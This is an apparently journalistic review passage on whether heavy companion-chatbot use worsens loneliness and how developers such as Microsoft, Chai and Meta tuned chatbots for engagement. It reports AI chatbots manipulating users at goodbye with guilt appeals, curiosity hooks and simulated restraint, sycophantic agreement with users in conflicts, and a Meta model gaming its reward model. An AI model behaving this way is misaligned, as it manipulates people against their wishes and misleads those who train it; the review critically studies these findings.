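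The regression coefficients are also easy to misread because the researchers converted daily time to standard deviations before running the analysis. Each coefficient is the difference in questionnaire points associated with one standard deviation more daily use, not one more minute or hour. Since most people in the sample stayed close to five minutes a day, a standard deviation is only a few minutes.

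The results may also be less precise than reported. One regression table lists 4,896 degrees of freedom (the number of observations minus the number of estimated quantities), but the trial had only 981 people. Five rows of data per person would make 4,905 rows, and subtracting nine estimated quantities would leave exactly 4,896. If the analysis treated each person's five rows as five different people, the true margins of error could be up to 2.2 times as wide as those reported.

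Phang and colleagues divided participants into ten equal groups by total usage time. The groups with the most use showed significant drops in socializing and increases in emotional dependence, and their problematic use also rose. Loneliness was the outcome that made the headlines, but the researchers did not report the same pattern for it.

### From minutes to hours

Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.32 minutes a day, slightly more than the five minutes the researchers asked for. The most active participant averaged 27.65 minutes. Heavy users talk to chatbots for an hour or more on most days, which is at least twice as long as that participant. Someone who talks for three hours a day spends about 34 times as long as the trial's average participant. Fang and colleagues note that they saw no extreme use.

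The revised version of their paper is called *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. "Extended" is accurate if it refers to four weeks of use, but a reader could easily take it to mean many hours of use a day.

The trial may have undercounted time. The researchers counted the whole gap between two messages as use if the messages came within a minute of each other, but only 15 seconds if the gap was longer. Someone who spent three minutes writing each message would get credit for a twelfth of that time. When the team compared this method with the actual length of voice conversations, it was reasonably accurate but tended to underestimate, and it probably underestimates typing time even more. The records also leave out anything participants did on other accounts or other chatbots.

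So a few slow typists may have spent an hour a day, and others may have had an occasional long evening that doesn't show in their monthly average. This does not support the claim about heavy use, because the analysis would have recorded these people as chatting for a few minutes and so could not show how an hour of chatting affects people.

The trend from the trial can't simply be extended to longer use. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each additional ten minutes a day went with a rise of 0.1 points in loneliness. Three hours would then go with a rise of 1.8 points, and a person who started at 2.5 would reach 4.3 on a scale that stops at 4. A straight line that fits well up to half an hour would have to bend before three hours, and the trial has no data to show where or in which direction.

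Talking to a chatbot for hours a day could be much more harmful than the short-term trend suggests, or less harmful. Unlike ten minutes on a bus ride, three hours must replace something, and for many people that will be sleep, work or time with friends. But a housebound person who chooses to talk for three hours may be replacing television, whereas many people in the trial were completing a paid daily task. The trial doesn't show which possibility is more likely.

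The researchers said much of this themselves. The joint summary says that the link between extended daily use and worse outcomes is "not causal" and advises against generalizing. Fang warned against concluding that more use will necessarily harm people, according to an article excerpted in MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*. Another excerpt, MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI says ChatGPT might be making its most frequent users more lonely*, reports instead that ChatGPT may worsen loneliness in "power users." This claim combines the two studies, and neither supports it. The power users were in the platform study, which did not give them a loneliness questionnaire. The trial did give its participants one, but none of them averaged even half an hour of use a day.

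*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a later trial that did include a group with no chatbot. For three weeks, 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games for at least ten minutes a day. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. After one and two weeks, the companion group reported a stronger desire to connect socially. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) adds that, four weeks after the trial ended, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

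This is better evidence about brief use than the OpenAI and MIT trial because it compares chatting with something else. But with about 90 people in each group, it could easily miss an effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, and it also covers only minutes of use. A trial of heavy use would have to recruit people who already talk to a chatbot for hours a day, ask a random half to cut back, and check whether they became less lonely than the others.

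## Whether heavy use makes people lonelier

Without such a trial, researchers have surveyed people who already use companion chatbots, given people a chatbot for a few weeks, and followed users for a year. The most detailed survey is *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. Yutong Zhang, Diyi Yang and colleagues at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon questioned 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. More intense users reported higher well-being, but people who used the chatbots mainly for company reported lower well-being, which was the finding in the headlines.

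### What the Character.AI survey measured

Only one of the seven questions on the intensity scale is about time. Another is about how many chatbots the person feels at ease with and can talk to about private matters. The other five are statements to agree or disagree with: chatting is part of the person's everyday activity, it is part of their daily routine, they are proud to tell people about it, they feel out of touch after a while without it, and they would be sorry if the characters were gone. The researchers converted the seven answers to a common unit and averaged them.

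Someone can therefore score high without spending much time chatting. Suppose Priya talks to chatbots for twenty minutes a day, confides in five characters, is very proud of her chatting and would hate to lose it. Dan talks for more than three hours a day, confides in one character and is ashamed of his chatting. With plausible answers to the other questions, Priya would score about 0.8 and Dan about 0.3, where 0 is the survey's average. The researchers checked whether to score behavior and attitudes separately. The two parts were highly correlated (0.88) and gave much the same results, but the behavioral part still combined time spent with the number of chatbots a person confided in.

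The well-being score is also broader than loneliness. It averages six questions, on life satisfaction, positive feelings, negative feelings, loneliness, social support and belonging.

Zhang and colleagues identified companionship use in three ways and got very different totals. When people had to pick one main reason for using chatbots, 11.8% chose the social option. When they described their relationship with the chatbots in a few keywords, 51% used words that a language model classed as companionship. The question gave "friend, system, partner, tool" as sample keywords, and two of those suggest companionship, so it may have prompted some of the answers.

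The third measure came from 237 people who donated their chats for an extra $20. They chose which conversations to share, and gave 4,664 sessions of about 100 messages each. One language model summarized each session, another classified the summary, and the researchers calculated the share of each donor's sessions that involved companionship. The researchers report that 92.9% of all donors had at least one such session, but only 47.8% of donors who had not chosen companionship as their main reason. These figures can't both be right, because they would require more than 200 donors to have chosen companionship, and only about 133 people in the whole survey did.

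It is also hard to tell from the chats whether a user is looking for company or making up a story. One sample that the researchers filed under emotional support describes a user asking a wise being for the strength to carry on a legacy during a conflict, which sounds more like a fantasy story than a request for comfort.

### More intense use went with higher well-being

People who used chatbots more intensely scored higher on well-being than others with the same main reason for using them, by 0.27 points per standard deviation of intensity. Those who came mainly for companionship scored 0.48 points lower than others who used chatbots equally intensely. The other two measures of companionship were also associated with lower well-being (−0.32 and −0.27). The link between intensity and well-being was less consistent, and it disappeared in the analysis of donated chats.

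The researchers then tested whether the link between intensity and well-being differed for companionship users. It did in one of three models, where the interaction, which is the difference between the two groups' slopes, was −0.31. In that model, one more standard deviation of intensity went with 0.30 more points of well-being for other users, but almost no change for companionship users (0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01). The table shows the well-being this model predicts, compared with that of someone of average intensity who came for another reason.

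| Intensity | Other users | Companionship users | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | −0.30 | −0.39 | −0.09 |
| Average | 0 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| One standard deviation above average | +0.30 | −0.41 | −0.71 |

Intense companionship users reported about the same well-being as casual ones. The gap between companionship users and other users widens because the other users score higher as intensity rises. The model doesn't show that companionship users felt worse the more they chatted, though the abstract could be read that way because it describes a "stronger" negative association among intense users. With only about 133 companionship users, the model can't rule out a slope of a quarter of a point in either direction. The other two models showed no clear interaction.

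Among companionship users, well-being was about 0.30 points lower for each standard deviation increase in how much they confided in the chatbot. This held only when the researchers identified companionship users by their stated main reason for using the chatbot. Among the most revealing messages in the donated chats, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% suicidal thoughts. People in crisis have more to confide, so the distress may well have come before the confiding.

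The survey was taken only once, so it can't show whether intense use or well-being came first, as the researchers acknowledge. The link between the two also doesn't show that intense use is good for people. Cheerful people may be prouder of their hobbies, and people inclined to agree with statements could score higher on both scales. But the survey doesn't support the claim that heavy use in general goes with feeling worse. In their MIT survey of 404 regular companion users, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes likewise found that usage did not directly predict loneliness. Neuroticism, social network size and problematic use helped explain it instead.

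### Small social networks and the press release

People with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to use Character.AI mainly for companionship, by about 3 percentage points per standard deviation of network size, as the social compensation hypothesis predicts. But there was no clear sign that companionship use made up for the missing people. If it had, network size should have been less strongly related to well-being among companionship users. A network one standard deviation larger went with 0.56 more points of well-being among companionship users and 0.49 among other users, a difference that could easily be chance.

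The survey therefore shows no sign that using chatbots for companionship offsets the effect of a small social network. A modest benefit is still possible, because the margin of error (−0.14 to 0.28) allows for an offset of up to 0.14 of the 0.49 points. The researchers also report a test that rules out any interaction larger than 0.10, but that is hard to reconcile with such a wide margin of error.

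They found some support for social substitution in an interaction of −0.11 between intensity of use and network size. They interpret it to mean that having more friends and relatives was associated with less extra well-being among intense chatbot users. But the regression fits equally well with another description, that intense use was associated with more extra well-being among people who had few friends. Intense users scored 0.72 points higher than light users among people with small networks, and 0.28 points higher among people with large ones.

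The university's publicity reversed this finding. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) says that intense use among people with smaller networks "was correlated with a poor sense of well-being." Intense users with few friends did report lower well-being than people with many friends, but they reported higher well-being than light users with equally few. A summary at the top of another version, Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users*, says that users with limited networks "felt more lonely after seeking emotional support from chatbots," but the researchers would have had to ask them before and after to learn that. *People With AI Friends Feel Worse*, an article about an earlier version of the paper, blames "heavy use of AI companions" in its subheading, but the article also says that the researchers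 had not established causation.

### Relief that lasts for a while

Earlier experiments had found that AI companions relieve loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Average loneliness in the chatbot group of 54 people fell from 33.5 to 26.8, a drop of 0.25 standard deviations. Talking to a person produced almost the same drop (0.24), while people who did nothing became lonelier. YouTube viewers' loneliness fell by 3.1 points, which was not statistically significant in a group of 37. The study tested each group's change separately, so these figures alone don't establish that the chatbot reduced loneliness more than YouTube did.

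In another of their experiments, people talked to a chatbot every day for a week and felt less lonely after doing so. But the relief did not build up from one day to the next, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas's later review. Similarly, a painkiller can help each time someone takes it without treating the cause of the pain. Relief that wears off also gives people a reason to come back.

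A later trial with university students was less favorable to chatbots. According to Metko's summary for the newsletter BrainPost, students spent two weeks either talking to a supportive chatbot, talking to a randomly chosen student or keeping a journal. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* reports that loneliness fell most among those who talked to another student, and that the chatbot did no better than the journal. The comparison between human and chatbot was not entirely even, because the paired students had first met briefly face to face, as De Freitas points out.

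### Trials lasting several weeks

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, which compared Replika with *New York Times* word games, also found no lasting effect on loneliness. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano of Princeton ran the trial and checked time-stamped screenshots to make sure people put in their ten minutes a day. Of the 183 people who started, 155 finished, which made a small effect even easier to miss. The companion group had a stronger desire for human contact after one and two weeks, by about half a point on a five-point scale, but no longer did by day 21.

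People who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to believe that it had helped their relationships, but how humanlike they found it was not linked to their scores on a separate questionnaire about social health. This is a reason to be cautious about surveys that only ask users whether a companion has improved their social lives.

Four weeks later, 40 of the 65 people in the word-game group who answered a follow-up had kept playing, compared with 14 of 65 in the Replika group who had kept using the app. Only six people were still using Replika at that point. Most people who are given a companion by a researcher soon lose interest, but heavy users are by definition people who did not, so these results don't show that companions are less habit-forming than Wordle for everyone. A trial could find no average effect even if the product harmed the one person in ten who kept using it.

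The UK's AI Security Institute ran a much larger trial to test whether a chatbot's manner matters. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that can be added to a model's internal representation of text. Adding it made the chatbot's replies friendlier and more personal, and subtracting it made them colder. They varied the amount to produce five versions of the same model, from formal to effusive. They then randomly assigned each person to one version and to conversations about either personal matters or British politics.

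The "dose" in the paper's title therefore refers to warmth rather than time. Everyone was supposed to talk for the same few minutes a day, for a total of 100 to 200 minutes over the month. A heavy user could reach that total in two or three days.

After four weeks, the warm versions had not made people any more or less lonely than the cold ones. The difference on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection was 0.04 standard deviations (margin of error −0.02 to 0.10). Emotional health did not differ either. Because the trial was so large, it rules out all but very small effects of warmth at this level of use.

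Warmth did increase attachment, though attachment was highest with a moderately warm version, not the warmest. People who talked to the warm versions were sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and more interested in having an AI companion in the future, by 5.8 points. They also found the warm versions more engaging, but that advantage shrank from 11 points to 4. Kirk and colleagues compare this pattern to research on addiction, which finds that people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

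They also classed 23% of participants as showing signs of forming a dependency, because their sadness at parting rose over the month while their enjoyment fell. That figure is less alarming than it sounds. About 68% of participants grew sadder at parting and 41% enjoyed the chatbot less, so 28% would show both changes by chance if the two were unrelated. The sadness also rose mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. Comparing the randomly assigned groups gives better evidence. One more person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 among people who also discussed personal matters.

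Like the OpenAI and MIT trial, this one had no group without a chatbot. The researchers compared the participants with 1,506 people in another study who had only one conversation, but they did not assign people to the two studies at random. After a month of daily conversations about personal matters, people's emotional health was no different from that of people who had talked to the chatbot once. Those who discussed politics did slightly better than either group. Daily emotional conversation apparently had no lasting effect, good or bad, at least in such small amounts.

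### Following people for a year

Longer studies can't control how much people use chatbots, but they can show whether changes in use or in loneliness tend to come first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. At least one survey was completed by 2,149 people, and all four by 979 (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). At any given time, 26% to 30% used chatbots for social purposes, including asking for advice about life decisions. The surveys measured how often they did this, not for how long.

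People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later. People whose use had increased also tended to feel more isolated four months after that. On a broader measure of social connection, less connected people also went on to use chatbots more, but using them more did not predict feeling less connected. In the Association for Psychological Science article, Dunn explains the difference by saying that the broader measure reflects a stable self-image, which chatbot use would change only subtly.

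Measurement error could also explain this result. The survey measured emotional isolation with a single question, which gives a noisy answer. Suppose Ruth has felt isolated for months but fills in the survey after a pleasant lunch with her sister and gives a low score. Her frequent conversations with Replika are then a better guide to how she usually feels than her score is. Four months later she gives her usual, higher score, and it looks as if Replika has made her lonelier. The effect of chatbot use did not appear on the broader questionnaire, which is less vulnerable to this error. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

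*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, November 2026) reports on 114 adults who had taken part in an experiment two years earlier. Some had talked to an assistant about social and emotional matters for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks, while others had carried on as usual. A year later, the two groups did not differ reliably. The group that had talked to the assistant reported more loneliness, but this was one of eight comparisons, and the difference was not statistically significant after correction for all eight.

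People's loneliness in 2024 was almost uncorrelated with their problematic use in 2025 (0.03). Their loneliness in 2025 was more closely related to it (0.29). This could mean that problematic use makes people lonelier, or that the two develop together when something else goes wrong. It fits less well with the idea that problematic users were simply lonely to begin with. But the study had 114 people, so the true value of the first correlation could be anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.21.

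People's overall motivation to use AI was a better predictor of problematic use. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on motivation in 2024 scored 0.37 points higher on a five-point scale of problematic use a year later. The motivation measure covered escape, company, entertainment and practical help, but the sample was too small to show whether one reason mattered more than another.

Suh and colleagues also conclude that what people use AI for matters more than how often they use it. Emotional use correlated at 0.69 with problematic use, compared with 0.44 for frequency. But part of the stronger correlation comes from overlap between the questions. The study counted people as emotional users if they used AI to manage their feelings or overcome difficulties, and its scale for problematic use covers turning to a chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety. The two scores would rise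 together even if emotional use did no harm. Only seven people scored above the middle of the problematic-use scale, so the study mostly compares people who have no problem with people who have a slight one.

### Which explanations remain open

The best-supported explanation is that lonely people turn to chatbots, which Folk and Dunn found with both of their measures. The evidence that chatbots then make people lonelier is weaker, but the trials don't rule out this effect, because they covered only minutes of chatting a day. A third factor, such as depression or a failing marriage, could also increase both loneliness and chatbot use.

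Loneliness and chatbot use could also each increase the other without producing a downward spiral. Suppose one extra point of loneliness leads to 0.2 points of extra use, and one extra point of use leads to 0.2 points of loneliness. One extra point of loneliness then adds another 0.04 points of loneliness, which in turn add 0.0016. The effect would grow without limit only if the two numbers multiplied to more than 1. In Folk and Dunn's survey, average social use hardly changed over the year, so runaway spirals can't have been common, although a few people may have experienced one.

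Heavy chatbot use may therefore make people lonelier, loneliness may lead to heavy use, or both may be true. Cutting back should help if heavy use is the cause, but if loneliness comes first, cutting back would take away a source of relief and leave the person just as lonely.

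## How chatbots have been built to keep people talking

How long people talk to a chatbot depends on the product as well as the person. Several developers have explained how they made conversations longer, and researchers have tested how companion apps respond when someone tries to leave.

### XiaoIce and turns per session

Microsoft launched XiaoIce, a companion chatbot with the persona of an 18-year-old girl, in China in May 2014. Its developers needed a way to tell whether it was improving, but small talk can't be judged right or wrong the way a ticket booking can. They chose to measure conversation-turns per session (CPS), the average number of turns in a session, where a turn is a user's message and the reply to it (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018, *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*). A user with sessions of 4, 10 and 55 turns has a CPS of 23.

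The first version of XiaoIce averaged 5 turns per session and the second averaged 7. The third reached 19 in 2015 and the fourth reached 23 in 2016, and the average stayed there until at least 2018. Sessions with digital assistants of the time lasted between 1 and 3 turns. Conversations between people averaged 9 turns in a user study by the XiaoIce team.

The developers knew they could raise CPS in ways that would annoy people. A reply such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can lengthen a session, but few people come back for more of it. They therefore averaged CPS over one to six months. They also added practical skills, such as dimming the lights, even though these made sessions shorter, because they expected a useful chatbot to keep its users.

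These precautions discouraged dull replies but not excessive use. XiaoIce's longest session in China lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes and had 7,151 turns, about one every 15 seconds. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018), an earlier paper, cites such sessions as evidence of the chatbot's value to users. Zhou and colleagues were more cautious and set a 30-minute timeout on sessions so that people would take short breaks for their health. This was an early time cap on a product whose developers were trying to lengthen conversations.

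One conversation that Zhou and colleagues present as a success shows how little the number of turns reveals about whether a conversation helped the user. A woman who has recently broken up with her boyfriend tells XiaoIce that waiting for a late train has exhausted her, and says good night. XiaoIce replies that it isn't sleepy yet. She says good night again at turn 7, adding "seriously," and XiaoIce jokes that it is almost morning. Two turns later it asks whether she ever feels lonely. She signs off at turn 33. The researchers believe that the conversation restored her confidence, and it may have, but it would count as 33 turns in the average even if she had spent most of it trying to get to sleep.

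### How Chai trained for longer conversations

Chai Research, which runs a companion app, used its users' behavior to find replies that would keep them chatting (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*). The researchers began with GPT-J, an openly available language model, and trained it further on novels, because training on ordinary conversations had made it bland.

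Next they needed examples of engaging and unengaging replies. Paying people to rate them would have been slow and expensive, so the team labeled them automatically. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent another message and unengaging if the conversation stopped there. A stricter version required two more messages.

The team used these labels to train a reward model, a smaller network that estimates how likely the user is to continue, given the recent conversation and a possible reply. When someone sent a message on the live app, GPT-J drafted four replies, the reward model scored them, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one. This method, known as best-of-N sampling, leaves the chatbot itself unchanged.

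Suppose a user writes at midnight that she has an early shift and should go to bed, and the chatbot drafts three replies. The table gives invented scores for each. Chai's app has a button for replacing a reply, so the team also trained reward models to predict whether a user would keep a reply, and whether she would both keep it and continue the conversation. The last column is the product of the first two chances, which assumes they are independent.

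| Draft reply | She carries on | She keeps the reply | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sleep well, and good luck tomorrow." | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| "What time do you have to be up?" | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| "Wait, I have a secret to tell you first." | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 |

If the app picked a draft at random, she would keep talking 47% of the time. If it always picks the draft with the highest score in the first column, it sends the one about the secret, and she keeps talking 70% of the time. That draft can score highest simply because earlier users stayed when they got similar replies, even if nobody at the company wrote the line or wanted to keep a tired woman awake. With the combined score, the question about her alarm narrowly ranks first, but the reply that lets her go to bed still ranks last.

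The company tested its reward models on large groups of users and reported that conversations became up to 70% longer. The gains were smaller in a 30-day test that also tracked whether new users came back.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User carries on | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User keeps the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

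These are relative gains. If 10 of every 100 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30% increase would raise that to 13.

The reward model that predicted whether users would carry on produced the longest conversations but brought back the fewest people. The retention figures have a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the gap between the first two rows is probably real. One likely reason for the low retention is that the labels treat the end of every conversation as a failure, whether the user was bored, had to leave, or had just received the advice she wanted. A reward model trained on these labels will tend to give low scores to replies that end a conversation satisfyingly. People usually replace a reply only because they dislike it, so whether they replace it is a better guide to what they want.

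### Meta's social chatbots

Meta has since used similar signals on a much larger scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained its main reward model on the choices of trained annotators, who picked the more engaging of two replies. Two other models predicted whether a user would send another message within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, and Meta used these predictions to help select replies for training. Meta then trained the chatbot itself on the winning replies so that it learned to write more like them, whereas Chai had left its chatbot unchanged.

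Meta compared each new public version with the previous one in a seven-day test on randomly chosen users. It measured "breadth," roughly how regularly people used the characters, and "depth," how much they used them if they used them at all. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised both measures, by as much as 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth. Nie and colleagues do not say whether depth means minutes, messages or something else.

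Version 12 was the exception. The reward model scored its replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on conversations from real users, but depth fell by 2.9%. The chatbot had learned to exploit quirks of the reward model instead of writing replies that people liked. The team now treats a rate above 65% as a warning sign.

Users' behavior therefore corrected the training when the reward model was wrong about what would engage them, but it couldn't correct the goal of engaging them. The team also monitored safety and how well characters followed instructions, but it judged these tests mainly by breadth and depth of engagement, and a week of use can't show whether people were better off for it. OpenAI, by contrast, says that it doesn't judge ChatGPT by time spent.

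### What happens when people say goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app, which gives the app a chance to persuade them to stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations across three datasets, and in more than half of very long ones.

The researchers tested six popular companion apps 200 times each. A language model played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a stock goodbye and recorded the reply. They judged the reply emotionally manipulative in 59% of tests on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies.

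Some of the judgments are debatable. The researchers classed a reply as manipulative if it made the user feel they were leaving too soon, but a friend might say "You're leaving already?" without manipulating anyone. On three of the apps, they picked popular characters at random, and a fictional kidnapper who grabs someone's wrist may only be playing the role users chose him for.

De Freitas and colleagues also leave open whether developers wrote instructions to produce these replies or the models picked them up in training. Chai had the lowest rate of the five, even though two years earlier it had tested a system that picked replies to prolong conversations. So selecting replies for engagement does not necessarily produce guilt trips, although Chai may have changed its system in the meantime. In an example outside the audit that is easier to attribute to the developer, Character.AI shows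 people who try to delete their accounts an automatic pop-up warning that they will lose "the love we shared," according to UBC.

To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies at random and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The table shows what they did next, and how common each tactic was among the manipulative replies in the audit, some of which used more than one tactic.

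| Tactic | Share in audit | Jessie's reply | Average stay | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | A friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Leaving too soon | 34% | "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Emotional neglect | 21% | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Pressure to respond | 20% | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Fear of missing out | 16% | "I want to say one more thing." | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
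| Restraint | 13% | Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | n/a | n/a |

The abstract reports that manipulative farewells increased engagement "by up to 14×." This figure refers to the number of messages, from a baseline of about one message for every four people. The most effective reply kept people for an extra 82 seconds on average. Someone who says goodbye five times a day and stays 82 seconds longer each time would spend about seven more minutes a day on the app, which is too little to explain why anyone talks for three hours.

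The comparison may also somewhat overstate the effect of pressure, because the friendly goodbye closed the conversation while most of the other replies left something to answer. An innocent question such as "Any plans for tonight?" might also have kept people talking, but the experiment did not include one.

Questionnaire answers from people who stayed linked their extra messages to curiosity and anger, but not to enjoyment or guilt. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people kept writing. In about three-quarters, the person repeated that they were leaving, and 43% included a polite reply. One participant whom Jessie had grabbed by the arm suggested talking again "after 8:00 pm EST."

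In another experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of "one more thing" worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. It made people more curious, but they did not expect to enjoy the rest of the conversation any more than people who received a neutral goodbye did.

In a final experiment, 1,137 people imagined receiving one of these replies from an app. On a 100-point scale, their intention to stop using the app averaged 46 after a neutral goodbye, 70 after the plea not to leave and 74 after the grabbed arm. After "one more thing", the tactic that had kept people longest, it was 43, about the same as after the neutral goodbye. Customers' complaints may therefore lead companies to drop the grabbed arm, but are unlikely to make them drop "one more thing". Lawmakers have begun to restrict designs of this kind.

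De Freitas has since proposed, in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, that guilt appeals work because they make people want to take care of the chatbot. On this theory, someone who leaves is both giving up a source of comfort and abandoning a companion that seems to need them. The experiment offers little support for this, since the plea not to leave was among the least effective tactics and guilt explained none of the effect. But participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and the theory predicts a stronger effect on people who are already attached. The British trial of warm and cold chatbots gives some reason to expect that. At the end of the trial, Kirk and colleagues let people spend extra time saying goodbye, and 44% did so. The odds were about twice as high among people who had talked to the chatbot for a month as among those who had had a single conversation,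 although the researchers had not assigned people to these two groups at random.

### Agreeable replies, memory and constant availability

Chatbots can also hold people's attention through features that developers add for other reasons. The best studied is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users and flatter them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. The study also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts whose writers the forum's members had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases.

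The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either an agreeable chatbot or one more likely to disagree. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the agreeable one became about one point more convinced that they were right and half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

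This evidence doesn't establish the "dependence" in the title. Cheng and colleagues asked people after one conversation what they would do, but didn't measure whether they came back or felt they needed the chatbot. The Reddit posts that the UBC team collected are closer to everyday experience. Constant agreement was one of the things that drew those writers in, but they already considered themselves addicted. So agreeable replies probably make people want to return, but their effect on emotional dependence over months is still uncertain.

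A company can end up with such a chatbot without looking at minutes of use. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of individual replies, and people tend to give higher ratings to replies that take their side. Something similar may be happening with warmth, which differs from agreement because a warm friend can still tell someone they are wrong. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on how much they tried to build a relationship with the user, and the scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was about halfway between the trial's unmodified chatbot and the version people became most attached to. The trial also found that much of a warm chatbot's appeal wears off within a month, so ratings from a first conversation overstate how much people will like it later.

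The evidence that memory makes chatbots more engaging is weaker than commonly assumed. Shi and colleagues argue that remembering personal details speeds up attachment, and want regulators to limit how much a chatbot can carry over from one emotional conversation to the next. But when Kirk and colleagues randomly gave some participants a chatbot that could draw on their earlier conversations, the feature had almost no effect on how engaging they found the chatbot or on their emotional health. It did make the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend. Participants noticed the difference, rating the chatbot's memory at 84 out of 100 with the feature and 33 without it. However, they had only ten-minute chats over a month, which gave the chatbot little to remember. Memory may matter more to someone who has confided in a companion chatbot for two years.

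Constant availability is harder to study because every chatbot has it. Shi and colleagues argue that because a chatbot is more reliable than a friend, people become more likely to turn to it the next time. They cite the OpenAI and MIT trial. Among participants assigned to personal topics, the preference for discussing personal matters with a human fell by 10.3% over 28 days, and the preference for an AI rose by 11.6%. Neither changed much among those assigned to impersonal topics. The researchers assigned topics at random, so the personal conversations probably caused the shift. But the trial did not vary availability, so preferences may equally have shifted because ChatGPT gave better support than people had expected.

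Unprompted messages, in which the chatbot writes first, start new sessions instead of lengthening existing ones. None of these experiments tested such messages, and XiaoIce's metric, average turns per session, would have been a misleading measure of their effect. Suppose someone has one session of 23 turns a day, and two messages from the chatbot bring her back for 3 turns each. Her total rises from 23 turns to 29, but her average per session falls from 23 to below 10.

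### Why minutes can't separate enjoyment from pressure

Suppose Ruth says good night to her Replika at 10:15 on two nights but keeps typing until 10:40. On Monday, she changes her mind about leaving because she remembers something about her sister that she wants to talk over. On Tuesday, the chatbot replies that it would be lonely without her, and she stays because she feels unkind leaving, though she still wants to go. The company's records show 25 extra minutes on both nights.

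A conversation is valuable to someone if they would choose it again knowing how it would turn out. Pressure prolongs a conversation when the person would rather leave but a reply makes leaving feel rude, unkind or like a loss. Curiosity falls somewhere in between. A good thriller also makes people curious enough to stay up late, but there is usually a next chapter to read. Jessie's "one more thing" was a stock line that the researchers had taken from a real app and used whatever the conversation had been about, so Jessie had nothing in particular to add.

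Other common measures have similar problems. A high rating just after a conversation may mean only that the chatbot took the user's side. Return visits are a better measure, as Chai's results suggest, but people can keep coming back to something they enjoy less and less. Shi and colleagues want regulators to stop companies from rewarding time spent, message volume or return visits in emotional conversations. This would remove a reason to pressure people, but companies would still need a way to notice when their chatbots get worse.

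One way a company could test whether people value the extra time is to give a random half of its users a plain goodbye whenever they say they are leaving, then ask everyone the next day whether they were glad of the time they had spent. If the group given plain goodbyes talked for ten minutes less and was just as glad, the extra ten minutes would probably have been worth little to them. If that group wished they had talked for longer, the company would have reason to believe that people valued the extra time.

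## Character.AI, from long daily use to bankruptcy

Character.AI's users had the long conversations that other developers were trying to produce, averaging 80 minutes a day according to its chief executive. The company still filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, about a year after it stopped letting minors chat freely with its characters.

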